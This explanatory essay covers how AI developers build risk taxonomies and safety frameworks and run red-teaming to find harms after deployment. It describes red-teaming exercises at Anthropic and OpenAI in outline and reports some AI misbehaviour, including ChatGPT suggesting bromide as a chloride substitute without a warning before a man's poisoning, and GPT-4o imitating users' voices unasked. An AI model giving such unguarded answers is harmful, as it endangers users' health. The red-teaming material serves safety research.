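# How frontier AI developers build and test risk taxonomies, and who identifies harms after deployment

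## What a risk taxonomy is and what developers use it for

A risk taxonomy is an organised list of the ways a technology could do harm, with definitions and rules for deciding which category a case belongs to. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They keep taxonomies for their own products, and universities and industry bodies publish others. A developer uses its taxonomy to write rules for users, choose tests to run before a release, build safeguards and decide what to disclose. Staff seldom test for a danger that nobody has written down, so the list strongly influences which harms a company finds itself and which it learns about from outsiders.

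### One harm, from model to patient

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who read that table salt, sodium chloride, is bad for health and decided to remove chloride from his diet as a personal experiment. He consulted OpenAI's ChatGPT and read there that bromide can replace chloride. He bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. He then came to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him, though he had no psychiatric history. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital put him under an involuntary psychiatric hold. Tests eventually showed a bromide level of 1,700 milligrams per litre, against a normal maximum of 7.3. He went home after three weeks in hospital and was still well at a check-up two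 weeks later.

How much the model contributed is uncertain because the doctors never saw the conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a remark that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about the purpose. This makes the patient's account believable but doesn't prove it. The doctors also thought the swap he had read about was probably meant for something like cleaning.

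Two international standards supply most of the terms for analysing such a case. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), usually cited as ISO 31000, is for any organisation and any kind of risk. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), or Guide 51, is for people who write safety standards for products. ISO 31000 defines a risk source as anything that, alone or in combination, can give rise to risk. The bromide case had several risk sources, of which OpenAI could change only two: a model that tended to answer chemistry questions without checking the user's purpose, and a service open to the public. The others were a user willing to experiment on himself and shops that sell the salt online.

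An event is an occurrence or a change in circumstances, and ISO includes expected things that do not happen. The missing warning and the purchase are therefore both events. The pathway is the whole chain from the model's reply to the poisoning. Harm comes at the end of the pathway, and Guide 51 limits "harm" to injury or damage to people's health and damage to property or the environment. This was a downstream harm because it appeared once the model was in use, through people and businesses that the developer does not control.

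Guide 51 and ISO 31000 define risk differently. In Guide 51, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how many people are exposed to the hazard, whether the hazardous event occurs, and how far people can avoid or limit the harm. Few people ask a chatbot how to replace chloride and fewer eat the substitute it suggests, so the probability of poisoning is low, but its severity is high. In ISO 31000, risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, good or bad. A consequence is any outcome that affects those objectives, including one that grows as effects cascade. This broader definition covers outcomes that Guide 51 leaves out. For example, an institutional reaction, such as hospitals rewriting their rules on chatbots after a poisoning like this, could count as a consequence even if it harmed nobody's health or property.

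The choice between these definitions affects which harms a taxonomy covers well. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) based their outline on ISO 31000 but gave Guide 51 priority on content, because they put protecting life and physical integrity first. A taxonomy built on the same preference will tend to cover poisonings better than changes in how institutions work.

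Under Guide 51, suppliers also have to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use that the supplier did not intend but that follows from readily predictable human behaviour. When a reporter asked OpenAI about the bromide case, a spokesperson pointed to the company's service terms, under which its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. People still ask chatbots about their diet, and the clause suggests that OpenAI had foreseen this.

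ISO/IEC ranks a safer design as the best remedy for a hazard, followed by guards and then information for users, which must not replace the other two. Terms of service fall in the last category. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* later reported that OpenAI had also said its safety teams were working to reduce the risk and to train its products to prompt users to seek professional advice, which is closer to a change of design.

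### The broad catalogue and the tracked list

Developers work with two lists of risks. The broad catalogue is meant to cover every kind of harm, from an offensive joke to a weapon. The tracked list contains only the few severe risks that a developer has committed to measure. The developer makes that commitment in its safety framework, a published policy on assessing and limiting such risks. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, presents the framework as an extra layer of scrutiny on top of a company's general risk policies. In June 2025 the association's members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each had a framework that covered at least two of three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and advanced autonomous behaviour,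 such as a system that pursues aims its makers did not intend or that rapidly improves itself.

Developers use an entry in the broad catalogue mostly to write usage rules, like OpenAI's clause on diagnosis, and to guide everyday product work. Engineers filter toxic output, test for stereotypes and factual errors, or train a model to refer people to a doctor. Developers publish some of this in model cards and system cards, documents that set out a model's intended uses and limitations, although Ziosi and colleagues called their adoption uneven.

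The risks on the tracked list are the main ones that can hold back a release, and developers use thresholds to decide when they should. An "enabling capability threshold" marks an ability that could make extreme harm possible if the developer released the model without further safeguards. For example, if a new model can help people of modest skill make a known chemical weapon, the developer must add protections and check whether the protected model meets another standard, the "acceptable training or deployment threshold". If it does not, the developer pauses or restricts training or release. The Frontier Model Forum values this if-then structure because it lets a company decide how to respond before the danger exists.

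To go on the tracked list, a risk must reach the scale the Forum describes, which is severe harm to many people or damage in the tens of billions of dollars. One man's poisoning, however severe, is far below that scale, so developers handle it with the catalogue and its milder tools.

Ziosi and colleagues found that many companies' frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and is inclined to do, and give less systematic attention to its affordances (the access and tools that a product supplies) and the setting in which people use it. Two products built on the same model can differ greatly in both.

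### From the first taxonomy to the first safety frameworks

Later work relied most on a catalogue from DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021). The researchers began it in autumn 2020 and finished in summer 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. They gathered candidate risks from research on AI ethics, AI safety, linguistics, race and gender, from civil society organisations and news reports, and from their own experience. The catalogue lists 21 risks in six areas. It describes the mechanism that produces the harm in each area and marks each risk as "observed" or "anticipated".

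| Area in 2021 | Risks | One of them | Nearest area in the 2023 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | 4 | Lower performance for some social groups | Representation and toxicity |
| Information hazards | 3 | Leaking private information | Information and safety |
| Misinformation harms | 3 | Material harm from misinformation, e.g. in medicine or law | Misinformation |
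| Malicious uses | 4 | Cheaper disinformation campaigns | Malicious use |
| Human-computer interaction harms | 3 | Overreliance on systems that seem human | Human autonomy and integrity |
| Automation, access and environmental harms | 4 | Undermining creative economies | Socioeconomic and environmental |

The bromide case fits the third row well, so a public catalogue had a category for it years before the man fell ill. A conference version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), also listed 21 risks but renamed some of the areas. It became a standard starting point, and *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks from many published taxonomies, used it as its initial framework.

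Weidinger and colleagues explicitly excluded risks from training a model, risks specific to one application, and risks that depended on capabilities several step changes beyond the technology of the time. The first safety frameworks began roughly where that taxonomy stopped, with the risks of more capable future systems. In late 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, and METR, a research organisation, published a primer on such policies. More than a dozen leading firms published their own after signing commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. These policies rely on expert judgement and worked-out scenarios because there is little history to draw on.

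The tracked list therefore overlaps with the broad catalogue but is not a subset of it. Both include weapons and malicious code, which the 2021 catalogue lists among malicious uses. The tracked list also includes models that automate AI research and so speed up the development of their successors, a risk that none of the catalogue's 21 entries covers.

### Three layers at which to look for a harm

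Defining a risk well does not settle where a tester should look for it. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) proposed three layers of evaluation, each covering more of the system's context than the last, and used misinformation as a worked example.

At the capability layer, testers examine the model and its parts in isolation and measure how often it produces false statements. Whether those statements deceive anyone depends on who reads them, in what setting, and whether the product labels machine-made content. Researchers study this at the human interaction layer by running experiments with users or watching them at work in a real hospital or office. The systemic impact layer covers effects on society, the economy and the natural environment. For misinformation, evaluators at this layer study whether people lose trust in shared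 sources, which depends partly on whether fact-checkers and other authoritative institutions exist. Evaluators don't have to take the layers in order and can work on all of them at once.

The bromide case shows why the first layer is not enough. The reply might well pass a test of factual accuracy, since bromide can replace chloride for some purposes. The danger becomes visible when a tester watches what someone worried about their diet does with the answer. How much damage a careless answer can do also depends on the wider system, including regulators and retailers. Bromide salts were once common in over-the-counter medicines, and bromism became much rarer after the US Food and Drug Administration eliminated the use of bromide between 1975 and 1989. Online sales have since made such substances easier to get.

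When Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations they knew of up to October 2023, they found most of them at the capability layer. Three quarters tested text output, four evaluations dealt with audio and none with video. Even a harm with many evaluations could be covered narrowly. Of the 83 evaluations of representation harms, 60 covered only text, and several of the bias tests looked only at binary gender or skin colour, leaving out age, religion, disability and class. Many more tools have appeared since, but the imbalance remains. In 2026 Ziosi and colleagues still described evaluations with representative numbers of human participants as uncommon, apart from basic red-teaming, in which people probe a model for harmful behaviour.

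### Four ways to miss a harm

Between a possible harm and a developer's response lie several steps, and the process can break at any of them.

1. Nobody listed it. None of the 21 headings of 2021 names cheating on school assignments, which Weidinger and colleagues called a common concern two years later.
2. Somebody listed it, but no framework tracks it. Bad medical advice was in the 2021 catalogue and lies outside the three domains that the big developers' frameworks shared in 2025.
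3. A framework tracks it, but nobody measures it properly. Developers track cyberattacks, yet Ziosi and colleagues found that their assessments often under-investigate how much a model improves a human attacker's abilities.
4. Somebody measured it, but nobody acted. Imagine a developer whose tests show a model past a threshold, and who releases it with no added safeguard.

The boundaries are less clear than the numbering suggests. School cheating could be classed as fraud under a broad reading, in which case the 2021 catalogue did cover it and any failure came later. Developers can also address a harm that no framework tracks, as OpenAI's work on health answers shows, but such a harm has no thresholds that could delay a release.

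The last failure can also happen without bad faith. A capability test measures what a model can do, which is only part of the risk, and Ziosi and colleagues found little guidance on how to turn such results into a judgement of risk. A safety team can get a worrying score and have no agreed way to decide what the company should do about it.

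## Drawing up the list of candidate risks

A developer's staff can build a broad catalogue of risks by merging others' published lists, analysing their own system for ways it could go wrong, or starting from a catastrophe and working out how a model could contribute to it. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed more than 100 techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They picked ten for developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. They advised companies to combine several techniques because each has a different focus and nobody has much experience with risks this new.

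### Merging published lists

*The AI risk repository* describes how a team led from MIT built its AI Risk Repository by merging published lists of risks. In April 2024 the team searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, and seven preprint servers. It looked for English-language documents whose title, abstract or keywords contained a term for AI, a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy", and one of the words "risk", "harm" or "hazard".

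Two researchers labelled a random sample of the results by hand. Software trained on those labels ranked the documents by likely relevance, and the researchers read until certain conditions held, such as 50 irrelevant documents in a row. They also checked where the software ranked four papers they already knew to be important. Because of a bug, one was several thousand places down, but it appeared near the top when they switched to a different model. This check could not reveal whether the software had missed papers the researchers didn't know about. To find more, they followed citations to and from the documents they had kept and asked experts what was missing.

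The team kept only documents that proposed their own classification of risks across several sectors, leaving out those about a single industry, kind of risk or product. It copied every risk category from each document as originally presented and recorded the page number.

To sort the risks they had collected, the researchers started with an existing taxonomy and changed it whenever a risk did not fit, until it covered the whole collection. They ended up with two taxonomies, because some documents classified the causes of risks and others classified the hazards and harms. The causal taxonomy classifies each risk by whether a person or an AI system causes it, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether the risk occurs before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy has seven domains, such as misinformation, divided into 24 subdomains.

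By March 2025 the MIT AI Risk Repository held 1,612 risks from 65 documents. Version 4 added nine documents in December 2025, bringing the total to 74 documents and more than 1,700 coded risks, according to the repository's *Repository Update* (2025).

The 65 documents mentioned 8 of the 24 subdomains on average, and the most thorough mentioned 19, so a developer who relied on any one of them would miss at least five. Merging the documents also filled the gap on school cheating in DeepMind's 2021 catalogue, since the Repository's subdomain on fraud and scams includes AI-assisted plagiarism in education. Most of the risks (62%) arise after deployment and 13% arise before it, which suggests that developers can't find most of them by examining a model on its own.

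A merged list can contain only risks that somebody has already published. The team also left out documents about a single sector, so the list may lack detail that a hospital or school would want. The number of entries on a subject reflects how often people write about it, which may have little to do with how likely or serious it is. For example, competition between AI developers accounts for only 1% of the entries but could still be a serious risk.

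### How a taxonomy helps and how it misleads

Koessler and Schuett strongly recommended that AI companies use risk taxonomies, mainly because people who look for risks without a structure are likely to miss some. A taxonomy also gives managers and researchers a common understanding of the risks, and can be used in other techniques, such as writing the questions for a checklist.

Analysts can also use a taxonomy's structure to think of risks that nobody has listed. Avin and colleagues (2018) sorted global catastrophes by the critical system that fails, the way the failure spreads and the reason nobody prevents it. The only AI risk they mentioned was the use of AI in weapons. Koessler and Schuett combined these categories differently and came up with another, in which food chains break down because they depend entirely on AI systems that people trust too much.

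Koessler and Schuett also warned that such lists are rarely complete, even though they are slow to make (the conference version of DeepMind's catalogue had 23 authors). They advised companies to keep at least two complementary typologies of catastrophic risks and to review them regularly, perhaps every three or six months. Ziosi and colleagues summarised the warning more strongly, saying that without empirical data, a taxonomy may give a misleading sense of completeness. This seems right to me, because readers can easily check whether each heading makes sense but have no easy way to notice a missing one.

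### Taking a system apart

Engineers in other industries look for hazards by examining one system closely. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team divides a system into parts and states what each part should do. The team then applies a fixed set of guidewords, such as "no", "more" and "less", to find ways the system could depart from that intention. It records the causes and consequences in a worksheet.

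Suppose a secondary school lets pupils use a general chatbot for homework. The intention is that the chatbot explains an idea, the pupil does the work, and the teacher marks it and learns what the pupil can do. An analyst could apply three guidewords to the help that a pupil gets:

| Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | A pupil hints at self-harm and gets no advice to talk to an adult | The model treats the remark as part of an essay | The pupil remains in danger |
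| More | The chatbot writes the whole essay | The developer trained it to do whatever users ask | The pupil learns little and gets a mark for someone else's work |
| Less | Explanations are worse in some languages | The training data contained little text in them | Pupils who already struggle fall further behind |

In every row, the chatbot gives the wrong amount of help. A pupil can also be harmed when the chatbot works as intended. Teachers may hear that pupils elsewhere are cheating with chatbots, and the school may buy software to detect AI-written text. If the software flags an honest essay, the school may punish the pupil who wrote it. An analyst who applies guidewords only to the chatbot's help will miss this harm, because the chatbot helped as intended. Applying "less" to teachers' trust in their pupils' work would reveal it, but few people would think of that trust as part of the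 system.

A general chatbot also has no single intended use against which to measure deviations. Writing a whole essay for the user is a fault in a school but may be what an office worker wants. Ziosi and colleagues note that methods engineers developed for bounded, predictable systems are harder to apply to general-purpose ones.

The structured what-if technique, or SWIFT, is quicker and looser. A team combines "what if" questions with guidewords about, for example, timing and amount. The team might ask what happens if pupils use the chatbot during an exam, or if the whole class uses it for the same essay. Other people can join in more easily than in a part-by-part study, but the answers depend heavily on who takes part. A teacher would know how a school handles suspected cheating, but a developer's engineers may not.

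In failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, a team lists the system's components and asks how each could fail, why, and with what effect. For the school, the components might include the model, a filter for dangerous content and a page where teachers can see pupils' conversations. The team would probably find that the filter could stop working without anyone noticing, but would be less likely to find harms that occur when every component works, such as pupils no longer trying to solve problems themselves because they get good explanations.

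Koessler and Schuett left HAZOP, SWIFT and FMEA out of their ten techniques. They considered HAZOP and FMEA to be hardware techniques that might be too simple for catastrophic risks with many interacting causes, and they thought SWIFT was too similar to fishbone analysis, which they preferred. Because their review was about catastrophic risks, it is weaker evidence against using these techniques for the smaller harms in a broad catalogue.

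### Working back from a harm

In a fishbone analysis, a team writes an unwanted event at the head of a diagram and draws a bone for each category of cause, such as people, equipment, methods and management. It then asks "why?" or "how might that occur?" along each bone until the answers stop being useful. If the event were "the school punishes an honest pupil", the team would list the detector's errors under equipment and the lack of an appeal under management.

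This is a good way to find the sources of a known harm, but someone has to think of the harm first. Koessler and Schuett also pointed out that if a team leaves out a category, it will miss all the causes in it, and that the diagram cannot show feedback loops. In the school, pupils might rewrite honest work to get it past the detector, which could make teachers more suspicious and lead the school to buy a stricter detector.

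System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) handles such interactions better. It assumes that accidents can come from the way parts interact, even if no part fails. For the school, the steps would be roughly as follows.

1. The team lists the losses it wants to prevent, such as punishing a pupil who did nothing wrong.
2. It identifies states that could lead to a loss, and constraints that would prevent them. One dangerous state is that the school mistakes honest work for cheating, so a constraint might be that it needs more evidence than a detector's result.
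3. It draws the control structure, which shows who controls what and what feedback they get. The head teacher sets the rules, teachers enforce them, and the detector gives teachers feedback.
4. It looks for unsafe control actions. A controller may fail to act, act in a situation where the action is unsafe, act at the wrong time, or continue for too long or stop too soon. Reporting an honest pupil is an action in the wrong situation.
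5. It looks for the causes of each unsafe action, such as a teacher's belief that the detector is never wrong.

A team using STPA can therefore uncover the false accusation only if it includes the school in its diagram. Koessler and Schuett say the system may contain only parts over which the organisation has some control. A school that carried out the analysis would include its teachers. A developer would probably include only its own product and treat the teachers as part of the environment, so it could miss a harm that the school could find, despite knowing the most about the model.

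STPA also takes a long time to learn and apply. Its inventors say it has revealed more causes than other methods, but experts still dispute this, and it may reveal different causes rather than more of them. Koessler and Schuett suggested that companies begin with simpler diagrams and save STPA for complex problems.

### Threat modelling

For the most severe risks, developers rely mainly on threat modelling, which they adapted from cybersecurity and national security. A threat model describes who might cause a harm, the steps they would take, what the AI model would contribute and what would result. According to the Frontier Model Forum, analysts can begin with a model's capabilities and project how people might misuse them or how they might lead to accidental harm. Analysts can also begin with a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how AI might make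 it possible. The Forum considers a combination of the two approaches most effective.

Researchers usually begin with preliminary research and conversations with experts to decide which severe risks to study closely. They then study those risks with forecasts, expert surveys, workshops, the history of similar technologies and tabletop exercises, in which participants act out how a crisis might unfold. They gradually narrow a broad danger such as "biological weapons" to a particular outcome and kind of attacker, for example highly skilled people who use a model to design a new biological weapon. The finished scenario specifies the attacker's tasks, the model capabilities they would exploit and the other tools they would need. Developers can then test for those capabilities and design safeguards against that attacker.

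In the school, an analyst working forward from a model's ability to imitate people might think of a fraudster who poses as the head teacher and asks parents for money. An analyst working backward from a theft of records from thousands of schools might find that a model could help attackers write convincing messages to staff. Both methods would probably miss the false accusation, because it involves no attacker and is far too small to be chosen as the starting catastrophe.

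Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, avoided the term "threat modelling" for the related reason that it implies a threat actor, which some AI risks do not have. He used "risk pathway modeling" instead and applied it to gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict as well as to the dangers that developers usually test for. Chin also noted that people often neglect second-order effects, which follow from an earlier effect. If automation caused mass unemployment, for example, political instability might be a second-order effect. The school's decision to buy a detector is similar on a small scale, because the school is responding to cheating or the fear of it.

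### Techniques adapted to AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to estimate how likely and how severe accidents are. Assessors go through four "aspects" of an AI system: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular domains, its affordances, and the areas of life it affects. They do not need to assume that the system has a single intended use.

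In a method the researchers call bottleneck analysis, assessors imagine raising one aspect of the system to its highest plausible level while the others stay the same, and look for harms that become possible. If the school's chatbot gained full access to pupils' records and could send messages, it could reveal one pupil's medical history to another, even if it were no more intelligent than before. An analyst who considered only the model's capabilities could easily miss this risk.

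Assessors also consider harm from competence, such as a chatbot writing an essay good enough to fool a teacher, and harm from incompetence, such as a chatbot explaining photosynthesis wrongly. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that standard measures such as accuracy detect failures more readily, although they expect harmful successes to do more damage. They also have assessors examine pairs of aspects, because two that are fairly safe separately may be dangerous together. Combinations of three or more are too numerous to check individually, so assessors rely on threats that people already know or can imagine.

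Assessors connect a system to its effects by tracing pathways forward from the system's aspects and backward from the harms. They also consider how a harm could grow or spread along the way. In one of the paper's examples, a biased medical diagnosis system causes many small harms that add up, and the bias spreads as other healthcare providers adopt similar models.

Working backward could lead an assessor to the false accusation. Starting from damage to people's opportunities, the assessor might ask how a chatbot could lead to a pupil losing a university place. In one possible chain of events, the pupil was punished because of a faulty detector, which teachers used because they feared cheating. To find this chain, the assessor has to look beyond the software to what happens in the school.

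Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over depth because, they argue, "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one. The most detailed entries in their taxonomy are only examples, and assessors have to add hazards relevant to the system they are assessing. The researchers suggest drawing on the AI Risk Repository, catalogues from fields such as cybersecurity, and ideas that a language model generates and people then filter. The method gives assessors more places to look, but what they find still depends on their knowledge and imagination.

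A team normally finishes by recording its candidate risks in a risk register. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that the register also include the scope, assumptions and methods of the search, and any changes between versions, so that an auditor can see where the team looked as well as what it found.

### What developers promise to do

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how a frontier developer would search thoroughly for risks. The developer would start with published lists, drop a risk only if scientists agreed that it was negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and write down its reasons. It would look for unlisted risks through open-ended red-teaming, in which testers can go beyond set categories. Finally, it would model step by step how each risk could lead to harm.

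*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria derived from this work. Both papers came from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. For each criterion, a framework got 0% if it did not mention the subject, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for partial treatment, and so on up to 100%. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher first scored most of the criteria, another first scored those on governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. The team then calculated weighted averages.

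The median score for risk identification was 16%. Cohere, Microsoft and Naver had the lowest, at 7%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 32%. The results varied between parts of the task:

| Part of risk identification | Results |
|---|---|
| Covering known risks | OpenAI 63% and Google DeepMind 43%; the rest lower |
| Giving reasons for leaving risks out | Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 above 10% |
| Finding new kinds of risk | Every company between 0% and 10% |
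| Modelling how risks lead to harm | Meta 41% and xAI 31%; the rest between 4% and 29% |

Amazon and G42 indicated that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks", but no company described a process intended to discover new categories of risk. Companies therefore have no good example to copy for this task, though they could improve in other areas by copying one another. A framework that matched the best competitor on every criterion would score 47% for risk identification.

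The scores are better evidence of what companies have promised than of what they do. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, because a research paper or model card may describe something a company did once, while a framework is a continuing commitment. Anthropic had described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but they gave no credit for practices missing from its framework. The Frontier Model Forum reported in June 2025 that some developers look for emerging risks by studying how people use released models and consulting experts in fields their frameworks don't cover. A company may therefore do much more than its score suggests. It may also do less than it promises. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results.

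The assessment has other limits. The criteria test whether a framework describes a process, so a badly designed process can still score well. The scores depend on judgement, although the researchers published their reasons for each one. The standard is demanding because it draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. SaferAI had also helped write G42's framework, which came third overall.

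Some of the frameworks have changed since then. The researchers assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, and Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026. Their scores therefore don't show whether current frameworks would do better at finding new kinds of risk. To score well above 10%, a framework would probably have to commit the company to search deliberately for risks outside its existing categories. Campos and colleagues also want the testers to have enough expertise, time and access to the model, and the developer to promise not to suppress outside testers' findings.

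## Red-teaming to find risks that are not yet listed

Unlike analysts working from diagrams and scenarios, red-teamers probe the model itself, so they can see what it does and change direction when something looks odd. The name comes from military exercises. In Cold War simulations for the US government, the RAND Corporation used red for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). The National Security Agency applied the idea to computer security in the 1980s, and AI developers borrowed it from that field.

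### Directed and open-ended testing

In directed red-teaming, testers look for a kind of harm that already has a category. For example, a developer might ask chemists to check whether a model gives dangerous help with weapons. In open-ended red-teaming, testers explore the model freely, and the developer categorizes the harms they find afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes much the same distinction between tests by experts in one domain and tests that explore new risk factors.

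Some definitions of red-teaming cover only the directed kind. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025) defines it as systematic attempts to make a model violate the developer's goal or policy. By that definition, the reply about bromide would count as a finding only if it violated an OpenAI goal or policy.

Researchers also tend to begin with a known harm. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 104 papers on red-teaming and related methods and found only two that left the definition of harm open at the start. Companies' promises also tend to start from known harms. Stelling and colleagues noted that one company promised in its safety framework to test for "speculative risks", but only within set categories such as biased output.

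### Anthropic's crowd-worker study

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a large, early open-ended exercise at Anthropic. The company paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to talk to an AI assistant and "make the AI behave badly". The workers saw a few example topics but no definition of harm. They chose their own topics, wrote down their plan, talked to the assistant, usually for one to four turns, and rated their success from 0 to 4. They made 38,961 attempts against twelve versions of the assistant, which differed in size and safety measures.

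The researchers grouped the attempts in two ways. First, they used a language model's internal representation of each conversation to plot similar conversations close together, and labelled the clusters by hand. Most clusters were predictable, such as requests for offensive language, but a few small ones involved animal abuse and subtle misinformation. Second, reviewers labelled a random sample of 1,000 conversations, choosing up to two of 20 topic tags for each. The researchers had based the tags on published taxonomies, industry rules on content moderation and the 100 most harmful conversations. Reviewers still used "Other" often, and the researchers concluded that a fixed set of tags was unlikely to be comprehensive.

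Raters often disagreed about whether an attempt had succeeded. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than by chance. On the five-point scale, the original tester and three reviewers reached 0.32. This rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they left out the original tester. None of these figures measures agreement on which of 20 tags fits a conversation, which could be lower.

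No crowd worker tried to get harmful code, although Anthropic had trained the models partly on computer code. Anthropic's own staff succeeded with kinds of attack that did not appear in the crowd's data. The crowd's attempts were also less varied than their number suggests, because about 50 people made roughly 80% of them and some reused one request with a few words changed.

### Choosing and briefing testers

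OpenAI has used outside testers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that staff first decide which areas to test and whom to recruit. For GPT-4 they prioritised natural sciences, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour, and for DALL-E 3 misinformation and bias in images. OpenAI's own teams usually choose the areas first because they know the early test results, and the outside testers then narrow or widen the selection.

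This assigns experts to the areas where the developer expects problems, but a harm outside those areas may have no tester who would recognise it. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) reports on a public red-teaming exercise and responds to the criticism that in-house teams favour the developer's categories over those that users would name. Using a crowd does not automatically solve the problem, however. Of the 115 Anthropic crowdworkers who answered a demographic survey, none reported being under 25, so the group may not have thought much about how chatbots affect pupils.

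The time available also matters. Feffer and colleagues examined six well-known red-teaming exercises in their 2024 paper. Crowdworkers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to return to harms that were easy to produce. Two exercises with experts lasted six or seven months before release. None of the six gave a crowd both plenty of time and open-ended instructions, which might have produced more varied results.

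OpenAI often gives testers looking for new risks an open-ended brief and lets them test as they choose. A more structured brief specifies the domains and threat models to test and the format for reporting findings. Vague instructions avoid steering testers toward expected problems but may produce findings with little relevance to real use. Anthropic kept its instructions loose to encourage creativity, and Ganguli and colleagues later acknowledged that they could have told the workers that attempts involving code were possible. One extra sentence might have prompted such attempts, but perhaps also led the workers to try fewer other ideas.

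In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of how red-teaming instructions are worded. They reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods and took real instructions from five organisations, including Anthropic's from 2022. A language model rewrote each set of instructions to name physical, psychological or autonomy harm at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. The same model then followed each version to red-team five models, and another model judged the responses.

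| Instruction | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Names a broad area of harm | 18.3% |
| Names a narrower area | 16.1% |
| Names one specific harm | 17.3% |
| Includes examples | 21.7% |
| Has no examples | 14.4% |
| Defines the harm | 15.1% |
| Does not define the harm | 18.7% |

Changing the area of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the model under test (1.31). The researchers concluded that coverage depends largely on how an exercise is designed, and that an exercise cannot rule out harms that were not named in its instructions.

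The experiment shows that wording affects results, but it is weaker evidence of which wording is best for discovering new risks. The researchers counted successful attempts at harms they had already named, so a high-scoring instruction did not necessarily reveal more kinds of harm. AI systems did all the testing, and people may respond differently. The results for examples and definitions are also less certain than the others because each feature came from particular organisations' instructions, which also differed in other ways.

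### Choosing what testers can see

A developer also chooses which version of the model to provide. Ahmad and colleagues set out the trade-offs:

| Version | What testers can learn | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | What the model can do at an early stage | It is harder to use and unlike the final product |
| Before release, with some safeguards | Whether the model refuses requests as intended | It still differs from the final product |
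| Before release, with safeguards on the model and the wider system | Whether some of the system's other protections work | It may lack the monitoring and enforcement that users will face |
| After release | How the whole product behaves | Users already have access |

Early versions of a model suit an open-ended search because later safeguards can hide what the model can do. However, some findings will be obsolete by release. Testing the model alone may also miss harms that depend on the product, such as those that arise when a chatbot remembers past conversations.

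The interface has a similar effect. Ahmad and colleagues note that a screen resembling ChatGPT encourages exploration, whereas one designed for labelling data guides testers through specific tasks. Access through code allows large-scale testing but requires more technical skill, which narrows the range of people who can take part.

### Turning findings into categories and tests

OpenAI asks its testers to document each finding, usually in a set format. A typical record contains the request and response, the category or domain, a risk level and notes on why the tester chose that level. The notes are especially useful for new risks. If the form offers only familiar categories, a tester who sees something strange will probably choose the nearest one, and the staff who count the results may never notice the strange finding.

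After a campaign, OpenAI's staff decide which examples fall under an existing policy and whether they violate it. If no policy applies, they must decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave. Testers of GPT-4o, which can hold spoken conversations, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. This was related to known risks of fraud and impersonation, but no fraudster was involved. OpenAI decided that the assistant should use only its preset voices, and built safeguards and a test that detects departures from them.

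Ganguli and colleagues described their method as bottom-up because they collected attempts first and sorted them later. They suggested combining it with a top-down approach, in which testers work through an existing taxonomy. This seems sensible because the taxonomy would have prompted someone to try code, and open-ended testing could find the harms that ended up under "Other".

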